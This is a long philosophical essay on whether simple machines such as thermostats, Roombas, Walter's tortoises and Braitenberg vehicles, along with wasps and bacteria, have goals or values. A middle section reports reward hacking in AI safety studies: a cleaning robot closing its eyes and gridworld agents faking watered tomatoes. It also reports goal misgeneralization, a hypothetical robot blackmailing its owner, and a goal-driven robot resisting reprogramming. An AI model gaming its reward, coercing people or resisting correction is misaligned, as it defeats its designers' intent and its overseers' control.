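Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera round and measures the colours in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue area and then continues. People watching it would probably conclude that its goal was to rid the world of blue objects. It might be a surgical robot for destroying cancer cells dyed blue, or a weapon for fighting terrorists in blue uniforms.

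Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector, which casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram every time it enters the room.

His other trick is to put a colour-inverting lens over the camera. A camera typically records a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, and inverting the colour turns each amount *x* into 255 − *x*. Pure yellow (255, 255, 0) therefore registers as pure blue (0, 0, 255), and blue objects register as yellow. The robot shoots at yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. It doesn't stop anyone from fitting the lens or compensate by aiming at whatever registers as yellow.

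(Taken literally, the program behaves oddly even without the lens. White is (255, 255, 255), with as much blue in it as blue itself, so the robot would also fire at white walls. With the lens on, it would fire at black ones.)

Alexander also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can learn exactly how a hologram projector works, but the robot still shoots at the hologram. With the lens on, the module realises that the robot is shooting yellow objects, and it may be horrified if it had thought it was on a quest against blue. This variation is less informative than it looks, because the module has no control over the laser.

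Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Someone could still attribute a goal to the robot by amending it to minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. But each new trick would require another clause in the goal. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, where a line with enough bends passes through every measurement so far but is useless for predicting the next one.

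One commenter objected that saying "this is the program, so there is no goal" is like saying "this is made of atoms, so there is no goal". Alexander answered that the two descriptions lead to different predictions, so the goal can't just be another description of the program. That is a good reply if the proposed goal is to have fewer blue objects in the world, but it works less well for other candidate goals.

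### What each account predicts

The commenter who made the point about atoms thought the robot was a control system. The controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the set point is zero, and firing the laser is the corrective action. On this view, a blue object that the laser can't destroy is just a disturbance too strong for the system to correct, like a night too cold for the heater.

Another commenter suggested that a control theorist should say the robot controls how much blue it *registers*, and the robot's behaviour with the lens on fits this description better. It no longer reduces the number of blue objects, but it registers yellow objects as blue and destroys them with its laser, so its blue reading falls as before. Likewise, the thermostat with a lamp beside it corrected the temperature at its sensor rather than the temperature of the room.

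Alexander objected that a robot whose goal was to perceive less blue would fire the laser once, at its own camera, and then do nothing more. One reply was that a system needn't pursue its goal efficiently. The thermostat doesn't pursue its goal efficiently either, since it just uses the only way it has of changing its sensor's temperature. This is a fair defence of the control account, but it means that having a controlled variable requires much less than having what Alexander calls a goal.

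The table applies three accounts to a Roomba with only Cruise and Escape and to the robot with the laser. The second column gives the behaviour one would expect from a machine that sensibly pursued its designer's purpose. In the third column, the controlled variables are contact with the bumper and the amount of blue registered.

| Case | Designer's purpose | Controlled variable | Program | What happens |
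|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba meets a chair | gets past and cleans behind it | turns until the contact ends | spins, then drives forward | spins, then drives forward |
| Roomba held in the air | stops, or tries to get down | makes no correction | drives forward | wheels keep turning |
| Roomba with a paint can | stops painting | turns only when it touches something | drives forward, spins at walls | black floor |
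| Laser robot and hologram | destroys the projector | keeps firing at the hologram | fires at the hologram | fires at the hologram |
| Laser robot with lens | removes the lens or allows for it | fires at yellow objects | fires at yellow objects | fires at yellow objects |

The program is right in every row, as expected, because the robots in these invented cases are defined by their programs. The controlled-variable account is never wrong either, but it leaves out most of what the Roomba does, because driving forward doesn't correct anything.

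Some commenters looked for a better goal to attribute to the laser robot. One proposal was that it prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. This is consistent with the robot shooting itself when it faces a blue-tinted mirror, since a wrecked robot will never again see blue without shooting. But if the camera is indestructible and the laser isn't, the robot will destroy its laser and from then on see blue without being able to shoot. A goal of only trying to shoot doesn't fit either, because the robot doesn't avoid a shot that would damage its program and stop it from trying. The person defending the proposal gave up at this point.

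### Wei Dai's robot

Wei Dai, commenting on Alexander's post, imagined a robot that behaves identically to Alexander's but does maximise something. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will turn that cell some other colour. Its utility function assigns lower value to worlds with more blue cells.

For example, if the grid contains three blue cells and each counts as −1, the current utility is −3. The robot predicts −2 if it shoots at a blue cell and −3 if it shoots at a grey one, so it shoots at a blue one. In the room with the projector, it makes the same calculation and fires at the hologram. The hologram is still there afterwards, but the way the robot makes predictions doesn't change, so it predicts −2 again next time. With the lens on, yellow objects show up as blue cells. Nothing in the robot's calculation favours removing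 the lens, because its model of the world doesn't include lenses.

This robot has a utility function but fails in the same ways as the robot without one. A robot's failures with the hologram and the lens therefore don't show on their own that it maximises nothing, because it may be pursuing a goal with a false picture of the world. Alexander is right that his own robot maximises nothing, but we know that from reading its program.

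The two robots would begin to behave differently if both had a module that updated their picture of the world after failed shots. After ten useless shots, Dai's robot would predict −3 for shooting at the hologram and would no longer favour it over any other target. If it also learned how projectors work, it would shoot the projector. The other robot would keep firing at the hologram because its program never uses predictions.

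Dai asked what his robot "actually wants", given that the world is not really a grid of coloured cells. One commenter thought it wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells in its model. Another thought its goal concerns a two-dimensional world, and that ours doesn't exist for it. A third suggested it would be happy to shoot out its own camera, but it could choose this only if its model included the camera.

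A different response was that the question doesn't matter to the robot. A person who learned that the world was very different from what she had believed could say that she was no longer sure what she wanted and would like to think about it, but the robot has nothing in it that could raise the question. Another commenter pointed out that being able to answer such questions isn't enough, because one could build a robot that replies that it wants to make babies happy and then goes back to shooting at blue.

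### The proofreader

The same problem had come up two years earlier in the forum discussion about the lifted Roomba. One member asked whether, if the Roomba's useless spinning shows that it has no values, the same is true of a sterilised dog that keeps trying to mate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the dog presumably doesn't know that mating leads to puppies, so reproduction was never its goal. The member therefore offered a human example.

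A man hires a proofreader to look for printing errors in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. She is to email him her results every day, and he promises to pay her at the end of the month. But he has given her a false name and an email address that nobody checks, and he will never pay her. She doesn't know this, so she works hard. She has an explicit goal of correcting the errors and a further goal of earning money, but she makes no progress towards either.

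The proofreader plainly has goals, so failing to achieve something doesn't show that a system lacks the goal of achieving it. A member on the other side replied that if someone told the proofreader the truth, she would investigate, confirm it and stop working, whereas telling a Roomba that its wheels are off the ground has no effect.

Someone answered that Roombas don't speak English. If an engineer programmed the robot to respond to being in mid-air, its behaviour would change too, but it isn't clear that this would be anything like the proofreader discovering that she is wasting her time. The switches that stop a real Roomba when its wheels drop work in much the same way as its bumper switches, and nobody supposes that the robot learns from a bump that it is failing to clean.

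### However someone tampers with it

In one thought experiment, a "superRoomba" considers the possibility that someone has suspended it in the air, and tests this by checking how its body responds when it moves. It then finds a way back to the floor, if necessary by hacking into its owner's computer and blackmailing him. Whatever trick someone plays on it, it eventually works out what has changed and gets the floor clean. An ordinary Roomba leaves the floor clean, black or dustier, depending on the trick.

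This suggests that a system has a goal if it reaches the same end however someone tampers with its surroundings. This criterion is stricter than the persistence that Nagel and others looked for, because the tampering can include changing the effects of the system's own actions. The thermostat connected to a cooler, for example, does not meet it.

The criterion, read strictly, is too demanding even for people. The proofreader will work all month for nothing if her employer tricks her carefully enough. A more reasonable version would count only tricks that leave some evidence for the system to find. It would also have to allow for systems that lack the power to act on what they find, since a man who knows he is locked in a cell still wants to get out even though he can't.

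The criterion is also too broad, because a cup of tea meets it without having a goal. The tea ends up at room temperature whether someone stirs it, covers it or pours it into another cup. A commenter on Alexander's post proposed that goal-directed behaviour varies its means with the circumstances while the end stays much the same, and that it often involves preparing the means before they are needed. This would exclude the tea, which does not act differently when someone covers it.

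We can imagine a series of Roombas between the ordinary one and the superRoomba, each slightly harder to fool than the last. The member who proposed the criterion accepted that having beliefs and values would then be a matter of degree.

Even if having a goal is a matter of degree, the degree is hard to assign. A Roomba with switches on its wheels stops when someone lifts it, but it can't detect that it is spreading black paint across the floor. Another might have a camera that detects the paint behind it but no way to tell when it has been lifted. Which is closer to having the goal of a clean floor depends on which situations we count and how much weight we give each.

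### Failures in real homes

Households also disrupt robots by accident. In August 2016, Jesse Newton of Little Rock, Arkansas, wrote on Facebook that his Roomba had started its nightly run after the family's puppy made a mess on a rug, and had spread the mess through the house. The post was widely shared, and iRobot, which makes the Roomba, told the Guardian that it saw this sort of thing a lot.

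A soft mess doesn't close a robot vacuum's bumper switches, so the robot treats it as open floor. Its brushes and wheels then carry the mess along, and the thoroughness that normally makes it a good cleaner makes the result worse. In South Korea in 2015, a robot vacuum sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and she had to call emergency services to get free.

Very dark rugs cause the opposite problem. The sensors that protect the robot from stairs shine infrared light downwards and detect the reflection. Some dark rugs reflect so little that the robot backs away as if it had reached an edge. If we assume only that it wants a clean floor, we wrongly predict that it will clean the rug. Adding that it thinks the rug is a hole lets us predict that it will back away, and that a paler rug will solve the problem. As with Dai's robot, ascribing a false belief as well as a goal can correct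 a failed prediction, though here a single wire from the sensor explains the behaviour just as well.

Manufacturers deal with such failures by adding responses to them. Five years after Newton's post, iRobot released the camera-equipped j7 and promised to replace any that failed to avoid pet waste. Each fix covers one situation and doesn't necessarily help the robot with the next unforeseen one, whereas the superRoomba could work out what to do without needing a new model.

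### A cleaning robot that closes its eyes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate several ways a learning system could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop, or use habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office. It has to avoid throwing away someone's phone, but it can't ask a person about every object it finds. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

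The robot with factory habits fails much as a lifted Roomba does, by continuing to do what worked somewhere else. A robot that closes its eyes fails in a way a Roomba can't, because it has to discover a new way of getting its reward. This failure is therefore evidence that the robot has a goal, though not the one its designers intended. Alexander thought his robot would also close its eyes if it really wanted to see less blue.

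These examples were hypothetical, but researchers soon produced similar behaviour in simulations. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues rewarded a program for every tomato that looked watered. One square in the simulated world changed what the program saw, so that every tomato looked watered whether it was or not. The standard learning programs they tested learned to go to that square and let the tomatoes dry out.

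Unfamiliar situations can also show which of two goals better fits a machine's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. Throughout training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. Someone who had seen only that it missed the coin might have concluded that it had no goal.

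### The wasp and the cricket

The most famous test of this kind involved Sphex, a digger wasp. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside alone. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

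Wooldridge compared this behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent, and Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) lists many others who repeated it, including Brooks and Millikan. He found that cognitive scientists had relied on Wooldridge's version without checking it.

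The French naturalist Henri Fabre first described the experiment in 1879. He reported forty repetitions with one wasp, and others in the same colony were just as persistent. In a second colony, however, the wasps repeated the routine only a few times before dragging the cricket straight in. At a third site, the wasps repeated it every time. Fabre concluded that instincts are perfectly suited to natural conditions and can't cope with artificial ones, although the wasps in his second colony had coped quite well.

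The Peckhams, who studied insects in the United States, later found that an American Sphex also pulled her prey straight in after they had moved it several times. Keijzer traces Wooldridge's version to a popular biology book of 1931, which mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty repetitions. Wooldridge left out that result, and he also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. According to Keijzer, later experiments with various digger wasps also gave mixed results, and endless repetition is not the norm.

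He suggests two reasons why the story has lasted. It is useful both to people who think human minds are very different from insects' and to people who think they aren't. It also appeals to the human tendency to sort things automatically into agents and non-agents, because the wasp seems to switch from agent to non-agent halfway through.

Even the wasp that repeated her routine most often is weak evidence against goals. Someone moved her cricket forty times, and she brought it back to the entrance every time, so she corrected the disturbance reliably. Her only failure was to repeat her visit to the burrow each time. Keijzer notes that there can be practical reasons for repeating the visit, and a wasp whose cricket keeps moving has no guarantee that the burrow is still as she left it.

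## Whether the goal is the machine's or its maker's

Even if a thermostat has a goal, such as keeping its sensor at 20°C, that goal might be the resident's. It might also belong to both of them. A courier who takes a letter to Lisbon makes the sender's goal his own for a few days because he wants the fee. The thermostat gets no fee, so if the resident's goal is also the thermostat's, something else must have made it so.

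### Why the goal looks borrowed

People who think the thermostat's goal really belongs to humans usually point to the people who set and designed it. A resident chose 20°C and could choose 15°C tomorrow. An engineer used a bimetallic strip to sense the room's temperature, and could have used the same strip to move the pointer of an oven thermometer. They also point out that the thermostat is unaffected by whether the room reaches the set temperature. If the heater breaks and the room falls to 5°C, the residents suffer, but the thermostat keeps signaling for heat and is undamaged.

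The resident's choice of temperature is weaker evidence than it seems that the goal isn't the thermostat's own. Sales staff can make a target their own even though their manager set it. A thermostat without a dial holds a temperature that no resident chose, but few people would say this makes the goal more its own.

The point about success is better, but a system need not benefit from achieving each of its goals. A woman who leaves money in her will for a library gains nothing when it opens, yet opening it was still her goal. At most, a system must have a stake in some outcome before any goal can be its own, and the thermostat has no stake in any outcome.

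### Learning and selection

Philosophers call a purpose or meaning *derived* if a thing has it only because someone gave it, and *original* otherwise. An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for other people to read.

Dretske gave a precise version of this contrast in a 1988 book. A drop in the room's temperature triggers the heater. But the bending of the strip switches on a heater rather than a doorbell because somebody wired it that way. Dretske called whatever set up the connection its *structuring cause*.

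*Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) explains the rest of the theory. One thing *indicates* another if it wouldn't have happened without the other, as smoke indicates fire. An indicator becomes a representation when indicating becomes its function. The thermostat's strip is a representation because a designer gave it the function of indicating the temperature. An indicator in an animal can acquire this function without a designer, as happened when the bird learned to peck at red pellets. In Stich's example, a rat learns to press a bar for food when a light is on. Training connects the pressing to a state of the rat's brain because that state indicates the light.

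In both cases an indicator controls behaviour because of what it indicates. The thermostat's strip was given that control by a designer who knew what it indicated and wired it accordingly, while the rat's state gained control through what happened to the rat. This is why Dretske thinks that the rat's state explains its behaviour in its own right and the strip doesn't.

The experimenter has to make pressing the bar rewarding for the rat, while an electrician can attach the strip to anything. This difference weakens the objection that the experimenter arranged for the rat to press the bar much as the electrician arranged for the strip to switch on the heater.

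Stich has a different doubt. Suppose the experimenter closes a switch, which turns on the light and also closes a second switch connecting the bar to the food. The rat's state then indicates the light, the position of both switches, and the fact that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich can't tell which of these the state has the function of indicating, and he finds no answer in Dretske's theory. Learning might therefore give a rat or a robot a purpose that nobody assigned, without settling exactly what that purpose is.

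Dretske told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have meanings of its own when it was new but might acquire them by learning. If so, the vacuum that learned to go through the doorway to the dirty kitchen at some point stopped serving only its makers' purposes. It is hard to say when, a difficulty Fodor raised by asking sarcastically whether a whistle blows when practice is over.

Millikan gives a much longer history the same role. On her account, a thing's function is roughly whatever its ancestors did that explains why copies of them still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals survived because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. A malformed heart that can't pump still has this function because its ancestors pumped. But a thermostat that lightning happened to assemble in a scrapyard would have no function, even if it held a room at 20°C.

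On this account, a tool can get its function from its designers' intentions or from a history of selection. The Roomba prototype that flung dirt about had the function of cleaning because its designers meant it to clean. An ordinary thermostat also descends from earlier thermostats, which manufacturers went on copying because they kept rooms warm. The heart has a similar history, except that people selected the thermostats. But something can have a function without having a goal of its own. The heart pumps for the sake of the animal it is in, and the thermostat may likewise work for the sake of the household.

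### A vending machine in Panama

In 1987, Dennett used the example of a soft-drink machine to argue that nobody has original purposes. An American machine contains a device that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a state that Dennett calls Q, which we can read as "this is a quarter". If a worthless metal slug puts it into Q, it has made a mistake. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. In the United States, a quarter-balboa counts as a slug too.

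In Dennett's example, the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picks this machine because it will accept quarter-balboas. Nothing inside it has changed, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and the US quarter is the slug. Dennett attributes this change to the new owner's choice. If the machine had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing, though someone might soon have noticed that it was useful and started using it for that purpose.

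Few of Dennett's opponents object to this. Fodor dismissed the example because he agreed that such machines have only derived meaning. But his opponents deny that people are in the same position. To change their minds, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and must spend about 400 years asleep in a capsule. She builds a robot around the capsule to find energy and keep it out of danger. She can't steer while she is asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans and deal with other robots on similar missions. It may take up projects that last a century, and another robot may talk it into something that kills her.

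Anyone who thinks that all artefacts have only derived purposes must also think that this robot's purposes are derived. But Richard Dawkins described living bodies as survival machines that natural selection built because they preserved their genes. If he is right, people are related to their genes roughly as the robot is related to the sleeper, and Dennett concludes that human purposes are derived too.

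A critic can object that genes don't want anything and natural selection had no purposes to pass on, so the first real purposes in the chain belong to animals or people and are original rather than borrowed. Dennett agrees that selection has no mind or foresight. He replies that it can still favour hearts for pumping blood rather than for the sound they make, and that only facts of this kind settle what any of our states is for. Where those facts leave the matter open, he thinks there is nothing further to find out. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that there may be no fact about exactly what they themselves mean, and many philosophers won't.

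Even if Dennett is right about people, the thermostat differs from them. A borrowed goal can be one that came from somebody else, or one that somebody else still decides. The sleeper's robot has borrowed goals only in the first sense, since she can no longer correct it. People who use contraception act against whatever "interest" their genes have in being copied, so their goals are borrowed in the first sense at most. The thermostat's goal is borrowed in both senses, because it came from the resident and she can still change it whenever she likes.

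### Who holds the dial

Powers thought that this continuing control from outside was the main difference between machines and living things. In *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, Cziko illustrates the difference with a car's cruise control, which has buttons marked "accelerate" and "coast" for changing the target speed. A human driver has no such buttons, so if his passenger asks him to slow down, he may do so, ignore her, or speed up to annoy her. The test for the controlled variable could find the same 65 mph target in the driver and the cruise control, so the difference is only in where the target comes from.

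Wiener's diagrams show the target entering the system from outside, which is right for a thermostat. Powers placed the target's source inside the organism and arranged the control systems in a hierarchy where higher systems set the targets of lower ones. In his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems*, Marken states the contrast strongly, writing that living control systems "control and cannot be controlled".

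That claim is too strong. During a fever the body works towards a higher temperature than usual, and aspirin brings the target back down, much like turning a dial. Cziko is more careful, saying that direct manipulation of a living system's targets is *usually* impossible and that nobody can guarantee a person's compliance without overwhelming force.

A machine that sets some of its own targets is also easy to build. Suppose a heating system forecasts the monthly bill and lowers the room's target by one degree for every £10 by which the forecast exceeds £100. If the forecast is £120, the target drops from 20°C to 18°C. Nobody chose 18°C, but somebody chose the £100 and the rule for lowering the target. An organism's targets have to start somewhere too. Powers traced them to inherited standards for the state of the body, which presumably came from natural selection. This leads back to Dennett's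 view of where purposes come from, though natural selection, unlike a machine's maker, can't reset an animal's targets during its life.

### Machines that recharge themselves

A thermostat keeps working even if the room never reaches the set temperature, but some simple machines stop working if they fail at their task. In 1948 and 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small robots in Bristol, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a switch that closed when the shell hit something, two motors, and two amplifying valves in place of a brain. Their charger was in a hutch lit by a lamp.

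A tortoise with a full battery headed for the distant lamp but turned away when it got close, because the light was too strong. As the battery ran down, the amplifier eventually became less sensitive, so the bright light no longer turned the tortoise away. If the tortoise happened to be near the hutch, it went in. Contacts connected its battery to the charger and cut off the motors until the battery was full.

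From 2004, iRobot sold Roombas that could return to a dock. When the battery's charge falls below a limit, the robot stops cleaning and searches for infrared beams from the dock. Two beams overlap in front of the dock, and the robot drives in along the strip where it detects both.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar looks rather similar. *Escherichia coli* swims more or less straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a new, largely random direction, as the Roomba does after a bump. If the sugar concentration has been rising over the past few seconds, it delays the next tumble. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, so it gains 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres per second, without steering.

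| | Tortoise | Docking Roomba | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to do this? (Dretske) | no | no | no |
| Where does the function come from? (Millikan) | Walter's intentions | its makers' intentions, and the copying of earlier models that worked | selection among its ancestors |
| Can an operator change what it is aiming at? (Powers) | only by altering the circuit | yes, the owner can press a button that sends it to the dock | not directly |

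Dretske's requirement excludes the bacterium along with the robots, because no bacterium learns during its life to swim towards sugar. Dretske accepted the general result and denied that any beliefs are innate. Dennett objected to this special treatment of learning. He would also count trial and error by a whole species, and would treat the differences between the three as matters of degree.

Recharging also weakens the argument that nothing in the machine depends on success, since a Roomba that can't find its dock stops working. This applies only to recharging. The robot's operation depends less on cleaning, the goal its owner bought it for, because it runs just as well in a filthy house as in a clean one.

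### Keeping oneself going

Enactivists, who trace minds back to the way living things maintain themselves, ask for more than a charged battery. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require an agent to meet three conditions:

- It marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to decide where it ends.
- It is the active source of what it does there.
- It regulates what it does by norms that arise from its own organisation.

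A person with Parkinson's disease distinguishes herself from her surroundings and produces her own tremors, but the tremors aren't actions because they don't follow any norm of hers. A kitten has a norm for its own temperature, but when its mother warms it, the mother is acting, not the kitten.

The second condition doesn't depend on who supplies the energy, as it did in the cyberneticists' treatment of active behaviour. A gliding bird uses the energy of the wind, and gliding is still something that it does. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a difference in who changes the conditions of the interaction. In simplified form, they write

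d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

where *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its surroundings, and *p* stands for some of the conditions under which the first two equations hold. Those two equations treat both sides alike. The third doesn't, because the change in *p* depends on the agent's state alone. When a diver jumps off a cliff, gravity does nearly all the work, but her muscles made the change from standing on rock to falling.

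A thermostat seems to do something similar, since its switch determines whether the room behaves as a heated or an unheated one. But one could also count the switch's position as part of *S*, which removes the asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this choice is often up to whoever writes the equations, and they would like a more principled test.

The thermostat clearly fails the other two conditions. A bacterium is a network of chemical reactions that produce its membrane and one another's ingredients, and a reaction cut off from the network would run down. So some surroundings are good or bad for the bacterium regardless of what any observer thinks. The thermostat can sit unused for ten years unharmed. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents only because their parts hold together and the whole does something a designer or observer finds useful. They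 conclude that a system is not a model of agency if it only meets norms set from outside. Enactivists object to robots with built-in value signals for the same reason.

### Does recharging count?

A robot that recharges itself is harder to exclude. *Defining Agency* requires a network in which every process depends on another and enables another, and it explicitly allows networks that aren't alive. A Roomba that docks itself comes quite close to meeting this definition, because it has to drive to the dock to charge and needs the charge to drive, so each process would eventually stop without the other.

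One answer is that a flat battery stops a Roomba but leaves it intact, so it will work as before once someone charges it. A bacterium that starves for long enough falls apart, because it uses food to rebuild its membrane and proteins, whereas a Roomba can't use electricity from its dock to repair a worn bumper.

*Defining Agency* suggests another answer in a footnote. Regulation has to come from the organisation of the whole system. A part that follows a fixed norm, whatever the state of the other parts, acts on the system like an outside constraint. The charge level at which the Roomba heads for its dock looks like such a norm, because an engineer chose it and the program only compares the battery's charge with it.

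The tortoise has a stronger claim to a goal of its own. As its battery weakens, the entire machine responds differently to light, so it needs no stored limit or separate circuit to determine when it goes home. Walter chose the components, but nothing in the tortoise corresponds to the instruction "return when the battery is low".

*E. coli* is a weaker case than the bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent, whose swimming response depends on its metabolism. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar may still swim towards it. Much of the response therefore depends on receptors that detect the chemical, whether or not it feeds the cell. *Defining Agency* leaves open how to treat useful mechanisms, such as reflexes, that operate independently of the rest of the organism.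 If the footnote is applied strictly, this part of *E. coli*'s behaviour has the same defect as the Roomba's docking. If it isn't, the main remaining difference between them is that the bacterium rebuilds itself.

It isn't obvious why a system must rebuild itself to have goals. A hunger striker pursues a goal by letting his body run down. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for him, because they accept that an agent's norms may also come from maintaining habits or a social identity. But this makes it easier for a machine to qualify. A robot might have a habit of circling the kitchen table that fades with disuse, and each circuit might lead it to begin another. The habit would then help sustain itself, although the robot's metal parts would be no more at risk than a thermostat's. Barandiaran and colleagues see research on robots of roughly this kind as a promising way to study agency.

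### Recent versions of the dispute

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, defends the enactivist view by tracing agency from self-maintaining protocells, very simple forerunners of living cells, up to human beings. He argues that autonomous systems far from equilibrium have a distinctive form of causation, in which goals replace equilibria and norms replace laws. This gives him a clear reason to exclude the ball in the bowl, which is settling into equilibrium. His argument less clearly excludes the tortoise, which has to keep returning to its hutch to keep its battery out of equilibrium with its surroundings.

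Other philosophers model agency on human intentional action. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The tortoise is then described only by what it lacks, such as beliefs and intentions. Starting from bacteria has the opposite drawback, because it can make self-repair look essential to having goals when it may be only how living things happened to acquire them.

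*Agency as Internal Control* focuses on hierarchy and control instead. When the Roomba docks, its battery check overrides its cleaning routines from inside the robot. That is a small amount of internal control, even though an engineer put the check there.

The agent may also include more than the machine. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), argues that the enactivist approach can support agency in systems that contain humans but aren't themselves human, such as combinations of people and machines. She notes that the three conditions in *Defining Agency* don't mention being alive. A Roomba and the owner who empties its bin and frees it from under the couch are probably too loosely connected to count as an individual in the enactivists' sense, because the owner manages perfectly well when the robot breaks. This makes it hard to attribute the goal of a clean floor to the pair.

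## What having values would add

A woman walking to catch a train sees a cyclist fall and lets the train go to help him, though she wouldn't have missed it to chat with a neighbour. Catching the train was her *goal*, an outcome she pursued. Her concern for people who are hurt is a *value*, a standard that matters to her and by which she ranks her goals.

Even if a thermostat has a goal, it may have no values. People have variously suggested that a machine with values would have to trade one outcome against another, notice its failures and protect its goals from change, endorse some of its desires over others, or care how things turn out. These criteria can be applied to the thermostat, a vacuum that returns to its dock to recharge, and one of Braitenberg's vehicles, which he explicitly says has values.

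### Braitenberg's third vehicle

Braitenberg's Vehicle 3c is a more elaborate version of the vehicles that chase or avoid a lamp. It has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter. The light and temperature sensors are wired to speed up the wheels, and the other two pairs are wired to slow them down.

Lecture notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg's account of how the vehicle behaves. It turns away from hot places, but it seems to dislike light bulbs even more than heat, because it turns towards them and destroys them. It slows down where there is plenty of oxygen or organic matter, so it spends much of its time in those places. Ferworn (2017) notes that it moves elsewhere when either runs low. Braitenberg writes that "you cannot help admitting" that this vehicle has a system of values and even knowledge.

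On the second page of the book, in a passage reproduced in Swarthmore College's *Cogs1 Spring 2007* (2007), he warns that we will be tempted to describe the vehicles in psychological language, although they contain nothing that we didn't put there. The warning doesn't settle whether the vehicle has values, since a machine might have values that somebody put there.

### Trading one outcome against another

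Someone with several values will give up a little of one thing for enough of another. An ordinary thermostat can't do this, because it controls only one quantity. A heating system that lowers its target by one degree for every £10 the forecast bill is over the limit does make such trades, exchanging warmth for money at a fixed rate.

Suppose the vacuum heads for its dock when its battery falls to 15%. It does this whether it has one square metre left to clean or fifty, so it isn't weighing the floor against the battery. A programmer could make it weigh them with a points system. Say each square metre of clean floor earns one point, getting stranded with a flat battery loses 30, and carrying on brings a 10% risk of getting stranded. The expected loss from carrying on is 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, so the vacuum should continue if it has 50 square metres left and return to its dock if it has one.

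Vehicle 3c makes trades without any points. To behave as Braitenberg describes, it needs crossed wires from its light sensors, which turn it towards a lamp, and uncrossed wires from its heat sensors, which turn it away from a hot object. Suppose that there is a hot lamp ahead and to the left. The light sensors read 0.8 on the left and 0.6 on the right, the heat sensors read 0.5 and 0.3, and every wire multiplies its reading by 0.5. These readings add the following to the speed of the wheels:

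left wheel: 0.5 × 0.6 (light) + 0.5 × 0.5 (heat) = 0.55

right wheel: 0.5 × 0.8 (light) + 0.5 × 0.3 (heat) = 0.55

Both wheels turn at the same speed, so the vehicle drives straight. If the lamp is slightly cooler and the left heat sensor reads only 0.4, the left wheel gets 0.50 and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. The strengths of the wires therefore determine how much light offsets a given amount of heat.

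But the vehicle only compares sensor readings, which isn't the same as ranking outcomes. Suppose it has a lamp of strength 4 on its left and a lamp of strength 1 on its right, and each reading is the lamp's strength divided by the square of its distance. If the strong lamp is 4 metres away and the weak one 1 metre away, the readings are 4/4² = 0.25 and 1/1² = 1, and the vehicle turns to the weak lamp. If both are 2 metres away, the readings are 1 and 0.25, and it turns to the strong one. A person might also settle for the nearer lamp to save herself a walk, but she could distinguish a lamp's convenience from its brightness, while the vehicle has only one number for both.

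The vacuum with the points system ranks outcomes consistently. If the programmer instead awarded a point for every square metre left dirty, the vacuum would stay in its dock, and its ranking would be just as consistent. So a machine can have a consistent ranking that seems not to matter to it at all.

### Noticing failure and protecting a goal

One sign that something matters to a person is that she resists losing it. Scott Alexander used this idea to defend his view that his blue-shooting robot has no goal. He wrote that if a robot really had the goal of killing terrorists, it would do anything it could to stop a hacker from making it build cars instead, because otherwise more terrorists would survive.

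Alexander later applied a similar test to people. A man on a diet feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him. He would feel no urge to press a button that put a cookie from the shop straight into his stomach, and he would happily press one that removed his urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the wish. Alexander therefore counts the boy's wish as a genuine preference and the man's desire for the cookie as a mere urge. One commenter made the same distinction between wanting peace on earth and wanting heroin.

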